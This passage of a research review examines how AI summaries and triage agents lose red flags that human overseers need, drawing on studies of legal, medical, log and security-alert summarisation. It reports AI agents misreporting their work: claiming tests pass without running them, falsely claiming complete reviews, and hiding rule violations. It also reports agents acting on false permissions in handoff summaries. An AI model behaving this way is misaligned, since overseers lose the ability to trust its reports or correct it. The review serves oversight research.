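| Second | 17 times | 62% | 68% |
| Third | 31 times | 46% | 74% |

The second and third rounds each cut the text only roughly in half but lost a quarter to a third of the remaining rules. Someone who tested only the first round and assumed the other two would go equally well would have expected 75% of the rules to survive all three. The model gave no sign that anything was missing and kept working, breaking the rules it had lost.

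*ConCise* (2026) explains why rewriting a running summary is risky. Each new version is based on the previous version and the new material, so a fact dropped from one version cannot return unless new material repeats it. The paper proposes adding a short note after each round and never compressing the old notes again. The notes get longer with every round, but early facts stay as they were.

*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (Pratapa and Mitamura, 2025) compared several ways to summarise collections of around a hundred documents. The hierarchical method summarises each document and then merges the summaries step by step. Its summaries became more abstract at higher levels and often dropped names and numbers. In a blind comparison of 62 examples, one of the researchers rated this method worst 44 times. A method that first searched for relevant documents was rated worst only four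 times, but it had a question to guide the search, which an overseer looking for unknown problems would not have.

Pratapa and Mitamura also found that the best intermediate outputs contained considerably more of the important information than the final summaries. Overseers should therefore keep the lower-level summaries and make them searchable. In Anthropic's system, an event missing from the usage summary may still be in an interaction summary.

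### Long inputs

Giving a model all the text at once avoids repeated compression, but the model may not use every part of a long input equally well. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that models did worse on information in the middle of inputs that filled up to about half of the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. As inputs approached that maximum, models increasingly favored information near the end. Models that monitor AI agents also tend to miss dangerous actions more often when the transcripts are longer.

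Zahn and Chana found no such weakness when they filled 97.5% of Claude's context window, but they told the model exactly which drug and target to look up. A summariser has to notice an unexpected event that nobody has asked about. The study of public opinions did test summarising and found no meaningful effect of order, so the problem depends on the task and the model.

One way to stop summaries from favouring the beginning of a document is to divide it into three parts, summarise each separately and give each a third of the space. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) identify this as one of the better methods in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* In their tests of small, older models, about 6% of summaries favoured the beginning. The method ensures that the model covers the end of the document as well as the beginning, but the model can still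 leave out a single strange event in the last part.

### Events that leave no text

Some anomalies show up in a log only as missing entries, which give the summariser nothing to condense. If an agent disables a backup job on Saturday, that day's log may contain the command, but the only sign in Sunday's log is that the usual "backup completed" line is missing. A skipped safety check or a machine that has stopped logging also leaves no entry to summarise.

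Language models have had trouble noticing what is missing from a text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were gone. It scored the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 69.6%, although the input was only about 5,000 tokens long. No model scored above 40% on changes to computer code. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested scored at least 86% on code and about 99.5% on poetry. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single omission would be especially hard for them to find.

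These models are now old, and a short program can compare two documents perfectly, but the difficulty persists in a more realistic task. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI systems that write notes of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and had a model grade each note against the transcript. When a note contained an added or altered fact, the model scored it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the set-up. When a fact was missing, it did so 50% to 63% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The model had a transcript that contained the missing fact, whereas someone reading Sunday's log has no second document that contains the missing backup line.

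Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook missing text because attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one piece of text to another, has nothing to act on in a gap. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average. Fox and colleagues note that a marker helps only if someone knows where the gap is. For scheduled events such as backups, an ordinary program can find the gap by comparing the schedule with the log, then insert "backup expected on Sunday, none recorded" before the model reads the log. This would not help with a check that an agent should have thought of but that was never scheduled.

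### Accepting the record's own explanation

Logs and transcripts contain an agent's explanations as well as events. The agent writes plans, describes its code changes and reports on its work, and a summariser can easily adopt these descriptions. METR's analysis agents did this when they played down a malicious code change. Anthropic found that a monitor can also accept an agent's reasons for thinking its actions are harmless.

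An agent's final report is an especially risky source. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with their plans and their actions. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actions. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log contained only searches through the test files and no test run.

The researchers also had a model check agents' claims against the logs. In a sample of 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, the model judged 67% to be supported, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. A model that checks another model's account can therefore still be too lenient.

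Agents can be least likely to report what an overseer wants to know. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined what 12 models reported after breaking a rule in simulated work. The six models with the highest violation rates disclosed the violation in only 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 sampled runs, while the other six disclosed it in most of theirs. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied.

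*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested coding agents on projects containing a file that could run in place of the software component the agent meant to use. The file ran in 62 trials, but the agents mentioned the security issue in only 13 of their final reports. In 46 of the 62 trials, they showed awareness of the risk somewhere in the transcript. One agent reported that the file had never run, although an independent audit had recorded 19 executions. A summariser that received only the final reports would have missed the problem in most of these trials. With the full transcripts, it would have had some sign of the problem in about three-quarters of them, and with the audit log, in all of them.

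### What a completeness score of 98% covers

Members of Anthropic's safeguards team compared interaction summaries with the original interactions and rated the summaries' accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale. They judged 96% sufficiently accurate and 98% sufficiently complete, meaning a rating of "Yes" or "Mostly", the top two grades. Sumers and colleagues describe the interactions as a "diversified sample" from real use and internal red-teaming, but do not give the sample's size or separate scores for harmful interactions.

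This is good evidence that the summaries were usually reliable. But the incomplete 2% could include every red flag, as in the earlier example of a summary that scored 99% for completeness.

A simple formula shows when the score does offer a guarantee. Let *c* be the share of summaries that are complete and *b* the share of interactions that contain a red flag. The share of red-flag interactions with complete summaries must then be at least

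1 − (1 − *c*) / *b*

or zero if that is negative. With *c* at 98%, red flags in 10% of interactions would guarantee that at least 80% of them had complete summaries. Once red flags fall to 2% of interactions, the guarantee disappears. The true figure might still be excellent, but the score of 98% cannot establish it.

A larger sample of ordinary traffic would not help much. If a red flag appears once in 10,000 interactions, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Including red-teaming was sensible because it adds harmful cases, but deliberate attempts to provoke misuse may be easier to recognise than an odd action during routine work.

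The usage summaries had a different weakness, because nobody in this workflow read the interactions behind a summary that raised no concern. Reviewers read the summary first. If they agreed that it suggested a violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues explain that having people read unflagged traffic would be impractical at this scale and could harm users' privacy.

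They then measured the precision and recall of the harm classifications against the reviewers' judgments. But if a usage summary omitted the harm, the reviewer, like the model, would have judged the user harmless. Suppose there were 100 harmful users, the summaries revealed the harm for 60, and the model classified 57 of those as harmful. Measured recall would be 57 out of 60, or 95%, but true recall would be 57%.

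The same gap affects Anthropic's finding that, apart from known red-teaming, the most harmful use it had seen was limited advertising spam. There may have been no worse behavior, or the summaries may have left it out. Anthropic's classifiers could also have caught it, but they mainly covered harms their designers had anticipated.

### Writing summaries that keep exceptions

The most direct remedy is to have the model list exceptions before it writes the general account. It goes through the records one by one and notes every departure from the task or the usual pattern, with an identifier for each. Software should then copy the list unchanged into every higher-level summary, so that later rounds of summarizing cannot drop anything from it. If 15 of 300 interactions each produce a 20-token exception, the list takes up 300 tokens, which fits easily into a 1,000-token summary.

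Fox and colleagues tested a similar idea on medical notes. Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking the note for each one helped detect omissions. Rewording the prompt or taking votes did not detect them well enough to be useful. A version that ran the listing and checking as separate steps found the omission in 24.6% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that followed the same procedure found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. In ten cases where the separate-step version and the best ordinary grader disagreed, a physician on the research team agreed with the separate-step version every time.

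That is a clear improvement, but even the better detector missed nearly two-thirds of the incomplete notes. The base-rate problem would also return for rare events. Suppose ten of 10,000 interaction summaries omit a red flag. At the rates in Fox and colleagues' test, the single prompt would catch about four of the ten and raise about 620 false alarms. It is also unknown whether listing exceptions first works as well for writing summaries of system logs as for checking medical notes.

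*Semantic Compression Trees* (2026) instead looks for exceptions after the summary is written. A model compares the summary with the original and extracts only what the summary leaves out, preserving numbers, names and dates. A version that needs less compute keeps sentences with many words that are not in the summary, which could suit logs because strange events often involve unusual file names or commands. The method is meant for retrieving knowledge. With a million log entries, it would extract an enormous amount of text, so an overseer would need to rank the extracts before reading any.

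The second remedy is to link the summary's claims to the raw records so that a reviewer can check them. Anthropic's reviewers used citations in this way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim such as "tests pass" to the command that ran the tests, and marking the claim if the log contains no matching command. Their comparison of claims and logs suggests that this would expose many unsupported claims, but they did not test it with readers.

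Links help overseers much less with omissions, because a summary doesn't link to what it leaves out. Anthropic's prompt asked for citations to *representative* interactions, which help confirm a pattern but are almost by definition not the exceptions. An overseer could also ask for the least typical interactions.

The third remedy, which researchers have tested most directly, is for the model to state what it did not read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models files to review, such as the code of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted into the models' context windows. The researchers used the log of each agent's actions to work out which files it had opened, counting a file as opened even if the agent had seen only one distinctive line.

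In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It disclosed this in only about a fifth of those runs, falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%, and did not mention the gap in the rest. Requiring agents to delegate to sub-agents led them to open more files but did not make them more likely to disclose the ones they missed. The researchers designed the tasks to make thorough reading difficult, so the rates would probably be lower for simpler work.

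Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but their readers knew that some files remained unread.

Asking the summariser what it skipped is therefore not enough. Software should work out which files were skipped from the log of what the model opened, as Smyth and colleagues did, and add them to the page's lines on what was not searched. This list does not rely on the model's own account, but it doesn't show how thoroughly the model read the files it opened. In 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

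## How often AI summaries omit important facts

The best counts of omissions come from law and medicine, where professionals have long written summaries themselves and can say, at least roughly, what belongs in one. In most recent studies from these fields, AI summaries omit important facts more often than they invent facts. The omission rate depends heavily on who listed the important facts and how long the source was.

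### Making the list and checking it

To measure omission, researchers list the facts that a good summary would contain and look for each one in the summary. If the list has 40 facts and the summary contains 30 of them, its recall is 75%. Researchers measure invented content separately, by checking each statement in the summary against the source. A summary with no invented content can still omit ten of the 40 facts.

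The list of facts can come from a summary that a professional wrote, but those summaries have gaps too. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of medical consultations and found that every note differed materially from its transcript. Notes averaged 7 discrepancies in one collection and 11 in the other. In the second collection, more than half of all discrepancies, whatever their severity, were missing facts. A test based on such notes can't penalise an AI summary for leaving out facts the clinician also left out.

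The other option is to extract the facts from the source and grade them by importance, but graders may disagree about what is important. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the same details without guidance, the models agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models that followed a written rubric reached 0.66. Two clinicians later applied the rubric to separate samples, and 25 of their 32 grades matched the existing ones exactly. The rest were one grade away. An overseer who wants to measure omissions in log summaries should therefore write down what counts as important before anyone starts grading.

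A fact can also be missing from a summary because it was never in the source. To account for this, *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) labels each statement in a clinician's note by whether the recording supports it, then reports recall separately for the two groups. The same labels would help an overseer distinguish facts the summariser omitted from facts that were never collected.

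Published omission rates vary enormously. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, cite figures from 3–4% up to 47%. Much of the difference comes from the unit of counting, since the low figure is a share of sentences and the high one is a share of whole summaries. If 3.45% of sentences involve an omission, as in one review of nearly 13,000 sentences, and omissions are independent, then the chance of at least one omission in 20 sentences is

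1 − 0.9655²⁰ = 0.50

The two figures could therefore describe summarisers of similar quality.

### Long legal cases

In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 American civil rights cases, most of them from 2025. Legal experts at the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a public website, had already summarised the same cases. A summary takes them one to four hours. Experts designed a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties, the judge's rulings and the terms of any settlement. The models' instructions defined these items, so it was clear what the summaries should include.

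For each item, another model extracts the relevant details from the expert's summary and the AI summary, then compares them. Recall is the share of the expert's details that the AI summary contains, and precision is the share of the AI summary's details that the expert gave. The table shows both as percentages, with recall for the shortest cases (about 32,000 tokens) and the longest (about 512,000). The last column shows the average length of the AI summaries of the longest cases.

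| Model | Context window (tokens) | Precision | Recall | Recall, shortest cases | Recall, longest cases | Words, longest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1M | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 536 |
| GPT-5 | 400K | 54.7 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 840 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1M | 66.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 560 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 200K | 63.6 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 41.9 | 779 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 200K | 62.4 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 567 |
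| GPT-4.1 | 1M | 63.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 767 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 128K | 61.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 | 37.2 | 379 |
| Qwen3 32B | 131K | 63.0 | 46.7 | 55.9 | 34.1 | 371 |
| Qwen3 14B | 131K | 66.1 | 43.4 | 53.7 | 32.1 | 331 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 262K | 69.3 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 318 |
| Gemma3 12B | 128K | 65.9 | 38.0 | 46.4 | 25.7 | 244 |
| Gemma3 27B | 128K | 64.7 | 37.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 | 268 |

Precision was about ten points or more above recall for ten of the 12 models. For the other two, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, recall was slightly higher. Dou and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly by omitting facts, which is reasonable for most of them. A precision of 67% does not mean that a third of the content was invented, because a true detail that the expert left out lowers precision as much as a false one. The measurement is also noisy. When several people extracted the 26 items from the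 same summary, their average agreement was 84 out of 100, so even a perfect summary would probably not score 100.

Recall fell for every model as the cases got longer. A likelier reason than missing input is that the models' summaries grew much less than the experts'. The experts wrote 470 words on average for the shortest cases and 1,339 for the longest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 405 to 560. Most of the models could not fit the longest cases into their context windows, so the researchers cut text from the end of each document, but recall also fell by 14 to 18 points for the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1, which could take in the whole case. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision rose from 63% to 68% as the cases got longer, so someone who checked only what its summaries contained would not have seen a decline.

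The models scored lowest on rare items. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for the filing date, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 for three items about settlements. Settlement terms usually appeared near the end of the record, and in only eight of the 100 cases, so these scores rest on little data. Still, the five best models all scored below 0.2 on settlements, related cases and court-appointed monitoring.

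The missing facts could be found. Dou and colleagues also tried splitting each case into pieces of 16,000 tokens and updating the checklist after each piece. This raised recall by 28 points on average, and by 37 points for settlements, compared with the top five models' summaries. However, wrong entries stayed on the checklist from one piece to the next, and the method scored lower overall than GPT-4.1 did when extracting the items from the whole case at once. An overseer who worries mainly about missed facts might still prefer this method if the list were short enough to check.

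For an overseer, the most relevant result is that the models did much worse on facts outside the checklist, which an expert had judged worth mentioning but nobody had told the models to include. The expert's summary included such facts in 78% of cases, with an average of 6.8 per summary. Dou and colleagues scored the models on these facts with F1, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4.1 did best with 17 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7, although it had scored 59 on the checklist. Some of these facts are trivial, such as a note that the case is closed, and two experts might well choose different ones, but red flags often fall outside the checklist too.

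These models are from 2025, and newer ones write better summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five later models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People who did not know the source of each summary rated the human-written ones 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness. They rated GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 slightly higher than humans for coherence. The gap in content is modest, but a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads would not notice it.

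### Clinical notes and discharge summaries

In medicine, some researchers have counted omissions and graded the possible harm of each. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, tested seven commercial AI scribes, which write up consultations from recordings. Actors performed eight consultations, and the researchers compared each product's notes with a human-checked transcript. Omissions made up 84% of all errors, and the median number of omissions per consultation ranged from one to six across products.

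Four doctors then graded each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). Only 5.3% of the omissions were serious, meaning an average grade of 4 or more, compared with 18.8% of the hallucinations and 17.6% of the other factual errors. But omissions were so common that they still made up 60% of the serious errors. A doctor who only checked the statements in the notes could therefore catch at most 40% of the serious errors.

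The scribes' notes also varied little in length. An 11-minute consultation about diarrhoea produced notes about as long as a five-minute one about headaches. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) found the same at a Dutch hospital, where GPT-4o's summaries ranged from 68 to 176 words and the physicians' from 40 to 966. The physicians apparently wrote more when there was more to report. A one-page report to an overseer may likewise omit more after an eventful weekend than after a quiet one, because it has the same space for both.

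Mehri and colleagues had clinicians rate an AI summary and a physician's summary for each of 292 patients without knowing which was which. The median completeness score was 4.5 out of 5 for the AI summaries and 5.0 for the physicians'. Because the AI summaries were more concise, the median total scores were identical. Yet 20 of the AI summaries, or 6.8%, scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of these lacked the clinical course, meaning what happened to the patient in hospital, and nearly half lacked the management plan. The true number could be higher because the raters did not have the patients' full records, so they could not have noticed an event that both summaries left out.

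*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), an American study of 100 hospital stays, had a similar result. According to JUCM, an urgent care journal, the AI summaries were less comprehensive than the physicians', though overall quality did not differ significantly.

Human summaries also omit important facts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians gave the AI summary the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases, and one of the clinicians' summaries had a significant omission. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention. Six physicians had each written their own notes on the same patients, and in the cases with omissions, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers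 take this as a sign that the items were minor. That is probably right for most of them, but the result would be the same if physicians and models tended to overlook the same important facts.

Omissions also appear to be the main problem in daily use, although counts from daily use depend on what busy people happen to notice. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 pieces of feedback from ten physicians who used AI summaries of patient charts. They reported 46 omissions and five hallucinations. The real ratio of omissions to hallucinations may be even higher, because missing facts are harder to notice than invented statements on the page.

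### Finding omissions without a reference summary

An overseer has no expert summary of the weekend's logs to compare with the AI summary. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for hospital records by dividing it into two questions about each sentence in a record: how likely a clinician would be to include its content in a summary (salience), and whether the AI summary contains that content (coverage). A sentence with high salience and no coverage is a possible omission.

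To estimate salience, Lin and colleagues used 2.9 million sentences of notes from 5,000 past hospital stays. GPT-5-mini labeled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary of the stay stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or left it out. The researchers then trained a small model to predict these labels from the notes alone. For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence by salience, and a larger model checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100. The uncovered sentences go to a clinician. The process takes less than 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

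On 750 stays that the model had not seen, the top 100 sentences contained on average 52% of the salient ones. The share was low largely because of the limit of 100. An average stay had about 595 sentences, of which about 220 counted as salient, so they could not all fit. The top 400 contained 92%. For a stricter version of the model, which counted only facts that the clinician had stated directly, the top 100 contained 79%.

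Those figures measure how well the system finds salient sentences, not omissions. Nobody knows what share of the omissions it catches, because clinicians would have to read the full record of each stay to find the rest. Lin and colleagues did measure the review burden. They ran the system on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it flagged about 25 possible omissions per summary. Two clinicians independently reviewed the ten highest-ranked for each summary. At least one of them confirmed 56% as real and important omissions, and both confirmed 28%. A reviewer would read ten sentences to find between three and six real omissions. When GPT-5-mini ranked the sentences instead, the confirmation rates were 33% and 7%.

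The clinicians disagreed on 70 of the 250 sentences, which again shows that even professionals with the whole record in front of them can differ on which facts are important. The review also included no decoys, such as sentences that the summary already covered, so it is unclear how readily the clinicians would have confirmed anything they saw. Even so, the two clinicians agreed on at least one important omission in 24 of the 25 summaries.

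Bedi and colleagues measured what share of omissions their system found, using labels that GPT-5 had assigned with the help of human-written summaries. The system found 89% to 92% of them, but the amount a reviewer had to read ranged from about two of eight sentences for short chest X-ray reports to 236 of about 359 for one hospital's discharge summaries. The second figure is high largely because the definition of an important omission was broad, and GPT-5 had applied that label to 61% of the sentences in those hospital records. Any system that pointed out nine-tenths of them would have to show the reviewer more than half of the record. An overseer with a million log entries would need a far narrower definition of what is important.

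### Handoff summaries and false permissions

AI agents also write summaries for themselves. When a long task fills the context window, the software has the agent write a handoff summary, deletes most of the history and lets the agent continue from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined how often such summaries contain rules that the record contradicts. This measures distortion rather than omission, so a summary could leave out half of the important facts without affecting the result.

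Chu gave two small open-weight models made-up office and coding tasks, along with a hidden ledger of what the agent could do with or without approval. Simple rules flagged suspicious summaries, and two AI readers checked them. The readers confirmed the following:

| Type of distortion | Qwen3-8B (1,044 summaries) | gpt-oss-20b (1,094 summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported restriction, such as a need for approval that does not exist | 1.2% | 2.4% |
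| Unsupported authorisation, such as an approval that nobody gave | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The true rates are probably higher, because nobody read the summaries that the rules had not flagged. The rates are also per summary, and a long task may need many summaries. If each summary independently has a 1.3% chance of containing a false authorisation, a task with 20 summaries has a 23% chance of containing at least one.

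Omissions seem to have caused some of the false authorisations, although Chu did not set out to measure omissions. In one task, a manager approved renaming a folder and withdrew the approval two steps later. The agent's summary mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal. Of 42 false authorisations in the tests on new tasks, 18 followed a withdrawn approval.

In two follow-up tests, agents that continued from a summary with a false authorisation took an unauthorised action in 24 of 120 runs. That number fell to 7 when Chu replaced the false sentences with neutral filler, and to zero when the agents had the full history. The frontier models in commercial products may do better. But an overseer who reads the later part of such a run would see an agent acting on what looks like a valid approval. She should therefore compare the permissions in a handoff summary with the original record.

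### A score of 97.5% without the red flag

Checklists, expert summaries and learned salience all measure whether a summary contains what summaries normally contain. Suppose a checklist for the weekend report has 40 items. Thirty-nine are routine, such as which agents ran, how many changes they made and whether the tests passed, and the last is that an agent switched off a backup job. A summary that omits only the disabled backup job scores 97.5%, while one that reports it but omits ten routine items scores 75%.

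Weighting the items by severity would correct this ranking. Draper and colleagues used a formula that turns a severity grade *w* into a penalty of e^*w* − e, so a grade of 2 gives a penalty of about 5 and a grade of 5 gives 146. If each routine omission has a grade of 2 and the missing backup has a grade of 5, the first summary gets a penalty of 146 and the second gets 47. Anyone who scores summaries for oversight should use weights like these or report the recall of serious items separately.

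But weights apply only to items on the list. If nobody thought to include backups, the checklist has 39 items and the summary that omitted the red flag scores 100%. Drawing up the list from the logs avoids this only if whoever does it recognises the entry as important, which is the same judgment the summariser got wrong.

Learned salience could make omissions of a new kind of event harder to catch. Suppose an overseer trained a system like OmitEHR on three years of weekend reports. In those years, staff switched off backup jobs 200 times for planned maintenance, and the reports never mentioned it because it didn't matter. The model would learn that such entries are unimportant. If an agent then switched off a backup without permission, the entry could look much the same as the earlier ones and rank far below the top 100, so the system would never check whether the summary covered it. The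 model would also learn to treat anything the reports' writers wrongly left out as unimportant. A fixed rule that always checks backup commands would solve this case, but only if someone thought of it in advance.

An overseer also cannot assume that recall is lower for red flags than for ordinary facts. The settlement scores and the facts outside the legal checklist suggest that it is, but the models that summarised medical trials regularly kept the adverse effects. To find out, testers need source records with known red flags. Real red flags are so rare that testers usually have to plant them.

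## AI triage of security alerts: how many attacks it dismisses

Security operations centres offer a good test of AI triage, because researchers can replay the records of a known attack and count how many of the resulting alerts a model dismisses. In a test published in October 2026, AI investigators organised in five common ways each dismissed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. A sixth system, designed to avoid the others' mistakes, dismissed only 3%. However, almost all the attack alerts came from two kinds of noisy scanning, and the sixth system dismissed four of the five that did not.

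### What happens to an alert

A security operations center (SOC) uses detection rules that raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, such as a burst of failed logins. A first-level (tier-1) analyst checks the surrounding logs, then either closes the alert or escalates it to more experienced colleagues. Those colleagues will soon notice if she escalates a harmless alert, but if she closes a real one, probably nobody will look at it again, and the attack can continue.

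Most alerts are harmless, usually because the rule correctly matched something suspicious that the organisation has a legitimate reason for, such as an outdated version of Java. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, who attributed most false alarms to these "benign triggers". Recognising one takes local knowledge. At one SOC, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a test scanner that a team member had set up and not documented.

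Analysts also see their tools' false alarms much more clearly than the real events those tools miss. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Five agreed that the tools often missed real events, six disagreed and nine were neutral.

The SOC with the undocumented scanner belongs to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115.6 million of its network alerts from 2018 to 2022. The SOC received about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and about 24,000 a day from December 2020. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of the later alerts, which still left almost 14,000 a day for a team of nine. At one minute each, these would take about 230 hours a day. The researchers worked out what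 had caused the later alerts:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempts | 3.9 million | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7.1 million | 49% |
| Unknown | 3.4 million | 24% |

About one alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, though the unknown group may contain others that the SOC missed. These 1,114 alerts came from only three attacks. One produced 1,101 alerts, another produced 12, and an internal user's cryptocurrency mining produced one, on a day with 24,921 alerts. A triage system that caught only the attack with 1,101 alerts would have a recall of 99% if testers counted alerts and 33% if they counted attacks.

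Four of the 11 successful attacks in the full four years were undetectable from the network alerts, so even perfect triage would have missed them. To save space, the monitoring software also merged repeated scanning alerts into one and dropped the list of targeted machines. As a result, Yang and colleagues could at first identify the target for only 52% of the later alerts.

This SOC is unusually busy because its network is open to outside researchers. According to *From Hype to ROI* (2026), published alert volumes range from a few hundred to well over ten thousand a day, and one source puts the median organisation at roughly 100.

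Many alerts get no decision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) calls the share of these alerts the uninvestigated rate. The available estimate comes from Prophet Security, which sells AI tools for SOCs and so benefits from a high figure. Davison (2026) reports in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* that the 250 professionals Prophet surveyed said their organisations left an average of 28% of alerts uninvestigated. An investigation took about 75 minutes. Sixty percent said an uninvestigated alert had later become a serious incident, and 40% said their organisations already used AI in daily SOC work.

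In the same survey, 40% said their organisations had switched off detection rules, or considered it, because they could not keep up with the alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that narrowing a rule has a permanent effect, whereas triage deals with one alert at a time. Someone could still find a wrongly closed alert in the discarded pile, but not one that a narrowed rule never raised.

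### The Target breach of 2013

People were dismissing real alerts long before AI triage. In November 2013, intruders entered the network of the American retailer Target, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software to send stolen card data out. Target's new malware detector, made by FireEye, raised an urgent alert, and another each time the intruders installed an updated version, according to press accounts collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). Target's antivirus software had flagged the same server around 28 November.

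The Associated Press' *Target says it ignored early signs of data breach* (2014) reports that Target's security team in Bangalore received the alerts and passed them to the head office in Minneapolis. The team there evaluated the activity and decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", a company spokeswoman said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Target knew of data breach Nov. 30, but declined to act*.

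The first data left the network on 2 December, two days after the first FireEye alert. The Department of Justice told Target about the breach on 12 December. The intruders had taken about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers.

The detector had worked and the first team had done its job, so better first-level triage would not have helped. The FireEye software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had disabled that feature. Alahmadi and colleagues say this is common, because false alarms make SOCs wary of automated actions that could disrupt the business. They suggest the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the new tool's alarm for the same reason.

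### Five ways to organise an AI investigator

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark for AI triage. The researchers replayed four days of recorded computer and network activity through real monitoring software. During those days, an intruder scanned a company's web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites, then probed other services and gained administrator rights on a machine. The researchers sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, of which 225 came from the attack and 1,022 did not.

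An AI agent started with a single alert and no other evidence. It could search the surrounding records by machine, user, network address or time, and then had to close or escalate the alert. The researchers compared five widely used ways of organising such an agent, all with the same search tools and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

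| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts closed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the previous result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
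| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks and raised the fewest false alarms. It also used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert, compared with 33,000 for Chain-of-Verification.

Escalating every alert that at least one approach flagged would have caught 199 of the 225 attack alerts, or 88%. It would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to analysts and required running all five approaches. All five missed the other 26 attack alerts, compared with about nine expected if their misses had been unrelated, which shows how much agents built on the same model and tools overlap in what they miss.

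### Why the agents closed real attacks

The researchers reviewed all 6,235 investigations. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that retrieved no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did.

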